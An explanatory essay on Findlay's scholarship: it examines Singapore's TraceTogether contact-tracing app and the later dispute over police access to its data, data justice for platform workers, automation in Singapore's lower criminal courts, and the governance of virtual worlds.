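The pandemic provides a harder test, because governments needed data quickly and people had strong reasons both to share it and to worry about it. Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. According to *Ethics, AI, Mass Data and Pandemic Challenges* (Findlay, Loke and colleagues, 2020), each phone broadcast a temporary identifier over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored the identifiers of nearby phones. If a user tested positive, the Ministry of Health asked for the stored records and traced the contacts. The app recorded who had been close to whom, but not where.

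Installing the app was voluntary, but according to East Asia Forum's *Tracing the problems with Singapore's COVID-19 app* (2020), users whom the ministry contacted had to hand over their data or face prosecution under the Infectious Diseases Act. Findlay and colleagues make a similar point about people under stay-home orders, who received text messages at various times of day and had an hour to report their location. They argue that someone who answers to avoid a fine or prison has not consented, just as a taxpayer does not consent to the state knowing their income.

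Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act generally does not apply to public agencies, but other laws limited what officials could do. A public servant who knowingly or recklessly disclosed data without authority could face a fine of up to S$5,000, two years in prison or both. However, some of the rules on using, keeping and sharing data were in government manuals that the public could not read, so citizens had to take them on trust.

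By 4 April 2020, about 16% of people in Singapore had downloaded TraceTogether. Findlay and colleagues thought that between 50% and 75% of a population would need such an app. The app captures an encounter only if both people have it. If users are spread evenly through the population, an uptake of 16% therefore captures 0.16 × 0.16 of encounters, or about 2.6%, while an uptake of 75% captures about 56%.

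#### Why people hesitated

Wee and Findlay, in *AI and Data Use*, looked for the reasons in app reviews, social media posts, news reports, published surveys and academic articles from several countries. They sorted the complaints into six groups: the data collected, how authorities behaved, the design of the technology, rights and liberties, the role of private companies, and what would happen after the pandemic. They argue that distrust made the technology less useful and less accurate, and that governments could restore confidence only by involving citizens from an app's design to its shutdown. They did no survey of their own, and they acknowledge that news coverage may have filtered the opinions they found. People who write angry reviews may also differ from the much larger number who never install an app.

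Ong and Loo (2021), in *Gauging the Acceptance of Contact Tracing Technology*, surveyed Singapore residents before the pandemic. (This is Wee Ling Loo, not Findlay's co-author Jane Loo.) For most kinds of personal data, respondents worried less about collection by the government than by a business, but their concern about the government was still moderately high. People with higher incomes, more education or more perceived exposure to AI worried more about the government collecting health histories, locations and the details of friends on social networks. This weakens Wee and Findlay's suggestion that much disquiet comes from ignorance. Better public information might even increase it. However, the survey measured general attitudes and cannot show who later refused the app.

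Findlay and Remolina wanted safeguards in place while governments were still introducing the technology, since nobody knew when the emergency would end. Besides the commissioner, they proposed automatic deletion of the data, a formal role for volunteer groups, and units that would run each surveillance technology under agreed rules and later shut it down.

#### The dispute over police access

Singapore's ministers relied on assurances about how the data would be used. In 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the contact-tracing app, said its data was "purely for contact tracing, period". In January 2021, the government told parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, the general law on criminal investigations. After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

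The dispute supports Findlay and Remolina's advice to settle the limits first. A law like February's would have had few drawbacks in March 2020, and ministers would not have had to retract a promise. The dispute also complicates the claim that trust depends on legal limits, because the police had acted under a published law. The problem was that this law allowed something ministers had ruled out, so people seem to need limits that match what their government has told them.

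Such limits may not increase uptake. Germany and Canada launched voluntary apps with strong privacy protections, but only about 29% of Germany's population had downloaded its app by January 2021, and about 16% of Canada's had by March, according to the Civil Service College's *Contact Tracing Tech Across the Data Life Cycle*. By the same calculation as before, Germany's app would have captured about 8% of encounters, even if everyone who downloaded it kept it switched on. Legal protection may have been necessary for trust in these countries, but it was not enough to make the apps work well.

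Singapore also used compulsion to raise participation. While few people were choosing TraceTogether, the government required them to scan a code with a second system, SafeEntry, to enter shops and other places, as We, The Citizens' *Thread* describes. The two systems later merged, and EngageMedia reports that the authorities enforced their use. The number of users was then a poor measure of trust, because people who distrusted the app still needed to enter shops. Compulsion also had limits. After an outbreak in July 2021, Findlay warned in a commentary summarised by Singapore Management University (2021) against relying too heavily on technology when people's behaviour works against it.

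#### Legitimacy and compliance

In *Rule of Law, Legitimacy, and Effective COVID-19 Control Technologies*, Loo and Findlay (2022) argue that the rule of law improves disease control. It makes a state's use of power less arbitrary, which increases trust and makes the state more legitimate in its citizens' eyes, so they comply more readily. Loo and Findlay examined this argument through selected case studies.

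*Rule of Law, Legitimacy and Effective COVID-19 Control Technologies* (Beqiraj, Bisoyi et al., 2022), a white paper whose co-authors include Findlay and Jane Loo, describes three kinds of arbitrary power. Power is uncontrolled when nobody limits it or holds it to account, unpredictable when people cannot know the rules, and disrespectful when it burdens some groups unequally. The TraceTogether dispute best fits the unpredictable kind, because users who believed what the minister said could not have predicted what the police might do.

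Beqiraj and colleagues found that the rule of law helped make states legitimate, but that its influence was "neither uniform nor consistent". Where people judged a government mainly by its results, whether it followed the rule of law had little or no influence on their approval. The researchers also mention causes of compliance unrelated to legitimacy, such as a community's capacity to cope and its memory of earlier crises.

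This result narrows Findlay's claim considerably. Legal limits should matter most where citizens expect their government to be accountable, and less where they mainly want it to be effective. To test that, researchers would have to classify a country by what its citizens expect before looking at how they behaved. Otherwise they could attribute high compliance after a scandal to the government's good results and low compliance to a loss of trust, and the theory would fit either outcome.

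Legal limits still have a justification that does not depend on uptake, because people can have a claim to know who reads their records even if the app would work just as well without telling them. A critic on an LSE blog called the choice between public health and privacy a "false dichotomy" that made it convenient for Singapore's government to introduce untested surveillance.

### Data justice and platform workers

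Under the heading "good governance and data justice", Findlay and Remolina call for explainable decisions, less bias, better cybersecurity and an end date for the use of data. They add that pooling data and building privacy into a design are not enough on their own. Their concern for justice is clearest when they discuss migrant workers, prisoners and people in slums, who often could not follow advice to keep their distance from others. They argue that regulators should not confine protection to places where people can already enforce their rights. They also want compensation for people harmed when data from a mass outbreak moves into other databases.

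Platform work raises the same issue of unequal power, and Findlay wrote two papers on it with Mabel Choo in 2021. Suppose a delivery company records how long its couriers take over each job, then uses these times to decide who gets the best shifts. Under Findlay's scheme of digital self-determination, the company would have to tell the couriers about this second use and negotiate over it. The couriers could point out that some restaurants are slow to hand over the food, and ask the company to stop counting the wait against them.

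But a courier who needs next week's shifts has little power to negotiate. The company can present its terms as an agreement and record in its log that it informed everyone. It might also disclose the delivery times but withhold the score it calculates from them, the kind of inference that divided the open finance workshop. Couriers would do better with a steward they choose collectively and a legal right to see the score. Their interests can also clash, since removing waiting times helps those who serve slow restaurants but makes others lose their place at the top of the list. Findlay's scheme would make that trade-off visible, but it gives couriers no way to settle it.

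### Data and poorer countries

Critics who write of "data colonialism" compare powerful firms taking data from people and countries to empires taking land and raw materials. Findlay's phrase "secondary data imperialism" suggests a similar comparison and emphasises what happens to data after its first use. In *AI and big data*, Findlay and colleagues use case studies of technology companies that monopolised data, often at the expense of underserved communities, and propose digital self-determination as the basis for a fairer arrangement.

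Many governments respond to foreign control of data by claiming sovereignty over it. Findlay is sceptical of this approach, arguing in the *12 FAQs* that states cannot effectively restrict data while also seeking the benefits of open access. He also argues that irresponsible access, such as hacking and unregulated trade, endangers security more than giving data subjects a say does. He expects open access to encourage more innovation than exclusive rights would.

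But open access does not benefit everyone equally. If a poor country opened its hospital records on equal terms, a foreign company with large data centres could build a diagnostic tool from them long before a local university could, and then sell the tool back to the hospitals. Patients would need to bargain over the tool's price as well as the use of their records, and their government may be the only party strong enough to do this for them. National control can also serve a government's own surveillance, which is a good reason to give data subjects a voice in it too.

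Findlay trusted companies less when writing about vaccines. In 2020 he and Benjamin Tham argued that a state cannot rely on the good intentions of successful manufacturers when profits are large and competition is weak, according to the summary in the Centre for AI and Data Governance's *COVID-19 Responses* (2021). They wanted law's standards of justice and fairness to counterbalance private property when world health was at stake. Markets in personal data also often combine large profits with weak competition, so the same argument favours giving digital self-determination the force of law.

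## Digital courts and order in virtual spaces

Findlay returned to criminal justice, his original field, to study what happens when courts go digital. In *Digitised Justice*, an article in *Criminal Law Forum*, Loo and Findlay (2022) ask whether technology gives accused people a better chance of a fair hearing or worsens an existing inequality. They use Singapore as their case study and worry most about its lower courts, which handle nearly all prosecutions. They draw their theory from two British studies of magistrates' courts, written when judges still took notes by hand.

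### Two tiers and the courtroom as theatre

Doreen McBarnet published the first study in 1981. The higher courts dealt with only 2% of cases. Their trials had lawyers on both sides and due process, the procedures that protect an accused person from unfair treatment, and this is how most people picture a criminal trial. McBarnet argued that the law itself gave the other 98% much less protection, so there were "two tiers of justice".

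Two ideas made this seem acceptable. One was that lower-court cases were trivial, although the state still thought them important enough to prosecute. The other was that they raised no legal questions, so the accused did not need a lawyer. McBarnet considered the second idea circular because cases look simple when no lawyer is there to raise a legal point, and their apparent simplicity then becomes the reason for not providing a lawyer.

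Pat Carlen, in *Magistrates' Justice*, described the lower courts as a kind of theatre that prevents defendants from taking part in their own cases. Defendants stand far from the bench and may struggle to hear. The police largely control the timing, and the professionals talk to one another in language outsiders cannot follow. Carlen compared this to the theatre of the absurd, in which plot and dialogue deliberately make no sense. Playwrights do this openly, but court officials present their methods as common sense, which makes them hard to challenge.

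Loo and Findlay accept that the two tiers do not fit Singapore neatly, because it has no juries and few defendants have lawyers in either the higher or the lower courts. They therefore redefine the divide, first as the gap between the justice people imagine and the justice they get, and then as the gap between physical and digital proceedings. This makes the theory easier to apply but harder to test. A researcher can compare the rules of two courts, as McBarnet did, but practice falls short of the ideal in every court, so finding that gap in one court does little to support the theory.

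### What the Singapore figures show

Singapore's State Courts hear about 99% of criminal cases, according to sources from 2017 and 2018 that Loo and Findlay cite. These cases are not all minor, because the District Courts, which are part of the State Courts, try offences that carry up to ten years in prison.

Guilty pleas account for most convictions. Figures from the Attorney-General's Chambers show that 810 of 851 convictions (95%) in January and February 2017 followed a guilty plea. The figures cover only two months. They also exclude defendants who were acquitted or had their charges dropped, so a smaller share of all defendants must have pleaded guilty.

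Loo and Findlay found no public data on how many State Court cases end in guilty pleas, how many defendants lack a lawyer or how many are acquitted. In place of acquittal figures, they cite the 99% conviction rate that Singapore's anti-corruption bureau reported in 2020, suggesting that other State Court cases may have a similar rate. This inference is weak because a specialist bureau may choose and prepare its cases more carefully than the police can for thousands of thefts.

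The courts also encourage early pleas. In late 2009 they began a pilot in which a judge meets both sides for about half an hour before trial and can indicate the likely sentence. At the time, 43% of trials were "cracked", meaning they ended on the first day or soon after because the accused pleaded guilty or the prosecution withdrew. By 2012 the pilot had resolved 75 of 119 cases before trial and saved 139 hearing days.

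Loo and Findlay acknowledge the savings but fear that people plead guilty because they cannot afford to fight. This has happened in at least two cases that reached the High Court. Yunami bin Abdul Hamid pleaded guilty to possessing cannabis for trafficking and received nine years in prison and six strokes of the cane. The High Court later quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, finding that he had pleaded under overwhelming pressure, including his inability to pay for a lawyer. Gao Hua's conviction was overturned for similar reasons. Two cases are too few to establish how common such pleas are, and the court did not blame technology in either. They do show that defendants can face severe punishment in a court that people regard as handling trivial matters.

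### How automation could widen the gap

Loo and Findlay argue that officials will first automate the cases they already see as trivial, and will design the technology to save time. Justice then becomes "depersonalised", because software replaces a conversation with a lawyer, clerk or judge. It also becomes "routinised", because the system offers the accused a few fixed choices and no way to raise anything else.

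Loo and Findlay also predict that machine learning software, which finds patterns in past data, might come to classify some cases as trivial. Suppose a court trains a program on ten years of records to pick cases for early resolution. If officials usually sent shoplifters without lawyers down that route, the program will do the same. Fewer shoplifters will then go to trial, so the next set of records will contain fewer successful defences, and a program trained on them will recommend even fewer trials. This is plausible, but Loo and Findlay give no example of a Singapore court using such a program. The two tools they examine most closely offer people fixed options or questions, so any harm would come from the tools' design.

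#### Pleading guilty at a payment machine

A driver who commits a minor traffic offence in Singapore may receive an offer to settle it by paying a sum of money. Loo and Findlay report that once the offer had expired, the driver could plead guilty at an AXS station, a machine also used to pay bills. The option covered offences that carried up to three months in prison. Drivers did not have to attend court, so they could plead guilty without speaking to a judge, a lawyer or court staff.

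Loo and Findlay object that the machine reduces a serious decision to yes or no, and that its convenience discourages people from contesting the charge. A person might, for instance, be charged with speeding because a camera photographed a car they had sold a week earlier. Someone in court might ask who was driving, but a person using the machine has to know already that the sale matters.

However, many drivers have no defence and would lose a day's pay by going to court. To find out whether the machine harms people, researchers would need to compare how often its users and similar drivers who went to court escaped conviction or received a lighter penalty. Loo and Findlay do not make this comparison. Their objection is strongest where it concerns drivers' lack of information. The operators could partly fix this by making the machine list common defences and offer a call with a lawyer before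 it accepts a plea.

#### Asking for leniency through a program

The second tool helped people write a mitigation plea, which gives a judge reasons for a lighter sentence. It belonged to the Primary Justice Project, a scheme for people on low incomes who intended to plead guilty. They drafted the plea by answering questions in a program, and a lawyer reviewed it in a one-hour consultation for a fixed fee. Loo and Findlay found no publicly stated restriction on the types of offence the tool could be used for. One mother had used it after being charged with shoplifting, which can bring up to seven years in prison when it counts as theft in a building.

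Accused people may not know which facts will persuade a judge, and standard questions can miss those facts. Someone might mention losing a job but not that they repaid the shop, because none of the questions cover it. Loo and Findlay doubt that an hour with a lawyer will always uncover such details. They also expect people with minor charges to use the program most, which would deepen the divide between automated and personal justice.

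Whether the program harms these people depends on what help they would otherwise have had. It is a poor substitute for a lawyer who takes on the whole case, but it probably helps someone who would have written the plea alone. Loo and Findlay mostly compare it with full representation. But their own account of legal aid suggests that many users would have had no such lawyer. The main scheme received about 2,400 applications a year, and only somewhat more than half led to full representation.

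#### Sentencing by algorithm

Loo and Findlay warn about future programs that could recommend a sentence by adding up the factors that made past sentences heavier or lighter. This would make sentences more consistent, but they fear that statistical correlation would replace legal judgement and leave the judge with little to do. Mitigation would suffer most, because it depends on what is unusual about a person. If only three of 20,000 past offenders were caring for a dying parent, a program trained on those cases would have almost no basis for deciding how much that should count.

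### Evidence on video hearings

Courts had used video links for years before the pandemic made them common. Loo and Findlay think these links turn the accused into a bystander. When lawyers share a document on screen, for example, the picture of the person giving evidence shrinks, and the court may miss gestures and expressions.

De Vocht (2022), in *Trials by video link after the pandemic*, examined four common assumptions: that video reduces human contact, weakens the defence, influences decisions and makes trials less legitimate. When Loo and Findlay wrote, there was hardly any research to test these assumptions against, and much of it was old or came from bail hearings and other short proceedings. That research gave Loo and Findlay some support. In British pilots, defendants felt that the judge saw them less clearly as people, and both they and their lawyers thought video harmed their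 relationship. In some British and American pilots, bail was higher and prison sentences were longer when defendants appeared on screen.

In other research, however, young people in detention in Britain and Australia reported feeling more confident and at ease on video, and young witnesses found it less stressful than going to court. The set-up also matters. In experiments on recorded interrogations, viewers were more likely to think a confession was voluntary when the camera showed only the suspect.

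A more recent national study, led by Carolyn McKay of Sydney Law School, helps explain the mixed results. It draws on 175 interviews and surveys with Australian judicial officers, lawyers and other justice professionals. According to the University of Sydney's *Digital courts risk deepening inequality* (2026), video often helps vulnerable victims and witnesses give evidence, but makes it harder for vulnerable defendants to follow their case and speak privately with their lawyers. Most of the defence lawyers interviewed said remote hearings could hide signs of mental distress or cognitive impairment.

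McKay warns of a "two-tier justice system" that divides people whom technology protects from those it fails, rather than higher courts from lower ones. The study supports Loo and Findlay's concern about defendants more than their general criticism of digital courts. Because it relies on professionals' observations, it doesn't measure whether video changes verdicts or sentences. McKay recommends that courts screen witnesses and defendants for vulnerability and keep face-to-face meetings for critical stages.

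The focus on lower courts has some support from England and Wales. *Sentencing Policy, Social Values and Discretionary Justice* describes how court closures, funding cuts and the drive towards "virtual justice" affected magistrates' courts most severely. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much of the damage technology caused.

### Public defence in Singapore since 2022

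Loo and Findlay's argument depends heavily on the shortage of lawyers, which Singapore has since taken steps to address. The Ministry of Law's *Public Defender's Office Commences Operations on 1 December 2022* (2022) announced a new office of government lawyers who represent people unable to afford their own. The government also raised the income limit for criminal defence aid from the 25th to the 35th percentile of resident households and extended the aid to most offences.

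By December 2023 the office had received about 1,700 applications and found almost 850 eligible, according to *5 highlights from Ministry of Law's take*, an article in the ruling party's magazine, *Petir*. In March 2026 the government said it would raise the limit on applicants' savings and investments from S$10,000 to S$12,000, according to *More vulnerable S'poreans to get access to legal aid* (*Petir*, 2026).

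Some clients of public defenders resemble the mother who used the mitigation program. The Straits Times' *Woman who stole milk powder for her kids* describes the defenders helping people take responsibility while making sure the punishment reflects their circumstances. Loo and Findlay feared that minor offenders would lose this personal attention.

The office still does not help everyone. Only citizens and permanent residents can apply, according to the Public Defender's Office, which excludes many of the migrant workers who concern Findlay elsewhere. Applicants must also show that they have limited means and reasonable grounds for their case. Public defenders have represented people accused of traffic offences, but Petir's *New Public Defender's Office offers pro bono legal aid for the needy* reports that the office does not cover summonses from statutory boards, including some for traffic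 offences. A driver at a payment machine may therefore have no right to a public defender and could plead guilty before finding out.

The State Courts have automated some of their work, but they have also added more human contact in some cases. They are working with community organisations to expand rehabilitation for offenders before sentencing, according to CNA's *More offenders in Singapore getting counselling and mental health support before sentencing* (2026).

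### Giving the accused control over data

Loo and Findlay still see a role for technology in courts. They ask policymakers to find where assumptions about trivial cases already deny people due process, and then to design digital systems that correct the problem. They cite the use of technology in alternative dispute resolution, which settles disputes outside court, as evidence that digital tools can support individual decisions.

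Loo and Findlay also want accused people to help manage the data on which their cases depend, through digital self-determination. They report that police in Singapore treat an accused person's first statement as belonging to the police, and that the accused has no right to see it. A right to a copy would let a defendant spot a mistake before deciding how to plead. Accused people also have a strong interest in how courts store their data. In 2018, someone exploited a loophole to open 223 State Courts case files online without authorisation, exposing names, identity numbers and addresses.

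But Findlay describes digital self-determination as consensual, and the accused cannot walk away from the police or negotiate with them as an equal. The prosecution must also be able to keep evidence that the accused would prefer to delete. Criminal procedure law would have to specify which records defendants can see, correct or restrict, just as legislation was needed to limit police access to contact-tracing data.

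### Law for the metaverse

Digital courts still rely on judges and the police. *Governing the Metaverse* (Findlay, 2025) is about how people can keep order in virtual spaces that have no courts or police of their own. The metaverse is a loose name for shared virtual worlds where people meet, play, work and trade. According to the publisher's description, Findlay argues that regulators cannot simply copy into these worlds the laws and markets of the physical world, which he calls "realspace".

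Findlay's alternative is a "new law" that helps communities change rather than only enforcing existing arrangements. Users would help govern their virtual spaces on the basis of digital self-determination and community bonds. Findlay particularly opposes treating the virtual world as new territory for private property. This position extends his earlier theory that law creates scarcity. Suppose a company sells 1,000 plots of land in a virtual town, where only its code and contracts keep land scarce. Under Findlay's approach, the town's users would help decide who may build there and what data the company may collect.

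It is less clear how the new law would deal with someone who refuses to cooperate. The users might expel a stalker from the town, but the stalker could return under another name. To prevent this, they would need the company to check identities, or a court in the physical world to order the stalker to stop.

In *The Metaverse Is Not a Place Apart*, a review essay on the book, Perez (2026) bases a wider objection on this kind of dependence. Perez argues that Findlay relies on a division between real and virtual space that his own analysis keeps undermining. Virtual worlds depend on physical infrastructure, company platforms, AI systems and outside legal institutions, and what happens in them can harm people in the physical world. Perez therefore thinks the task is to govern one mixed system rather than invent a separate law for virtual space.

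In that system, law, code and platform rules keep affecting one another, and none has full control. In the virtual town, the company's rules may forbid stalking while its code still lets a blocked user come close. A court could order the company to change the code, but might need the company's own records to establish what happened. Perez argues that Findlay's "new law" does not explain how authority works under these conditions. He wants a legal theory with several layers of rules, any of which may yield to another. He draws partly on algorithmic constitutionalism, the subject of Perez and Wimer's *Algorithmic Constitutionalism* (2023).

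Findlay accepts part of this in his endorsement of the *Research Handbook of Metaverse and Law*, where he writes that digital life currently means "keeping one foot in realspace", so law can still influence the metaverse through the people and physical things it depends on. Findlay, Halim and Schönborn's *Governing Virtual Wonderland* (2026), a collection of essays by younger writers, includes a chapter by Daniel Matter on power in a "hybrid world". Findlay's work with Loo also fits Perez's view, since a guilty plea on a screen can send someone to a physical prison.

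Findlay could give up the idea of a separate virtual realm and keep most of his proposals, because users can help write a platform's rules even if national law also applies. But he would need to say which decisions belong to users, which to the company and which to the courts, and where users can appeal if the company ignores the agreed rules.
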